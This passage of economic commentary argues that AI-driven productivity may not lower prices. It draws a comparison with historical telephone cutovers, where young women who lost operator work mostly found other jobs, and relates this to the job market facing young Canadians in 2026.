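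Lower prices may not help much in other industries either. The firms that Genre and Parpais surveyed expect AI to raise their productivity over the next three years, but they do not expect to cut their prices significantly. Employment could still recover without price cuts. Telephone charges usually rose after a cutover, yet in most cities the young women still found work. The exceptions included the cities where the Depression was worst. Young Canadians looking for work in 2026 face a milder version of the same problem, because American tariffs and a recent surge in population have added to the competition for jobs.
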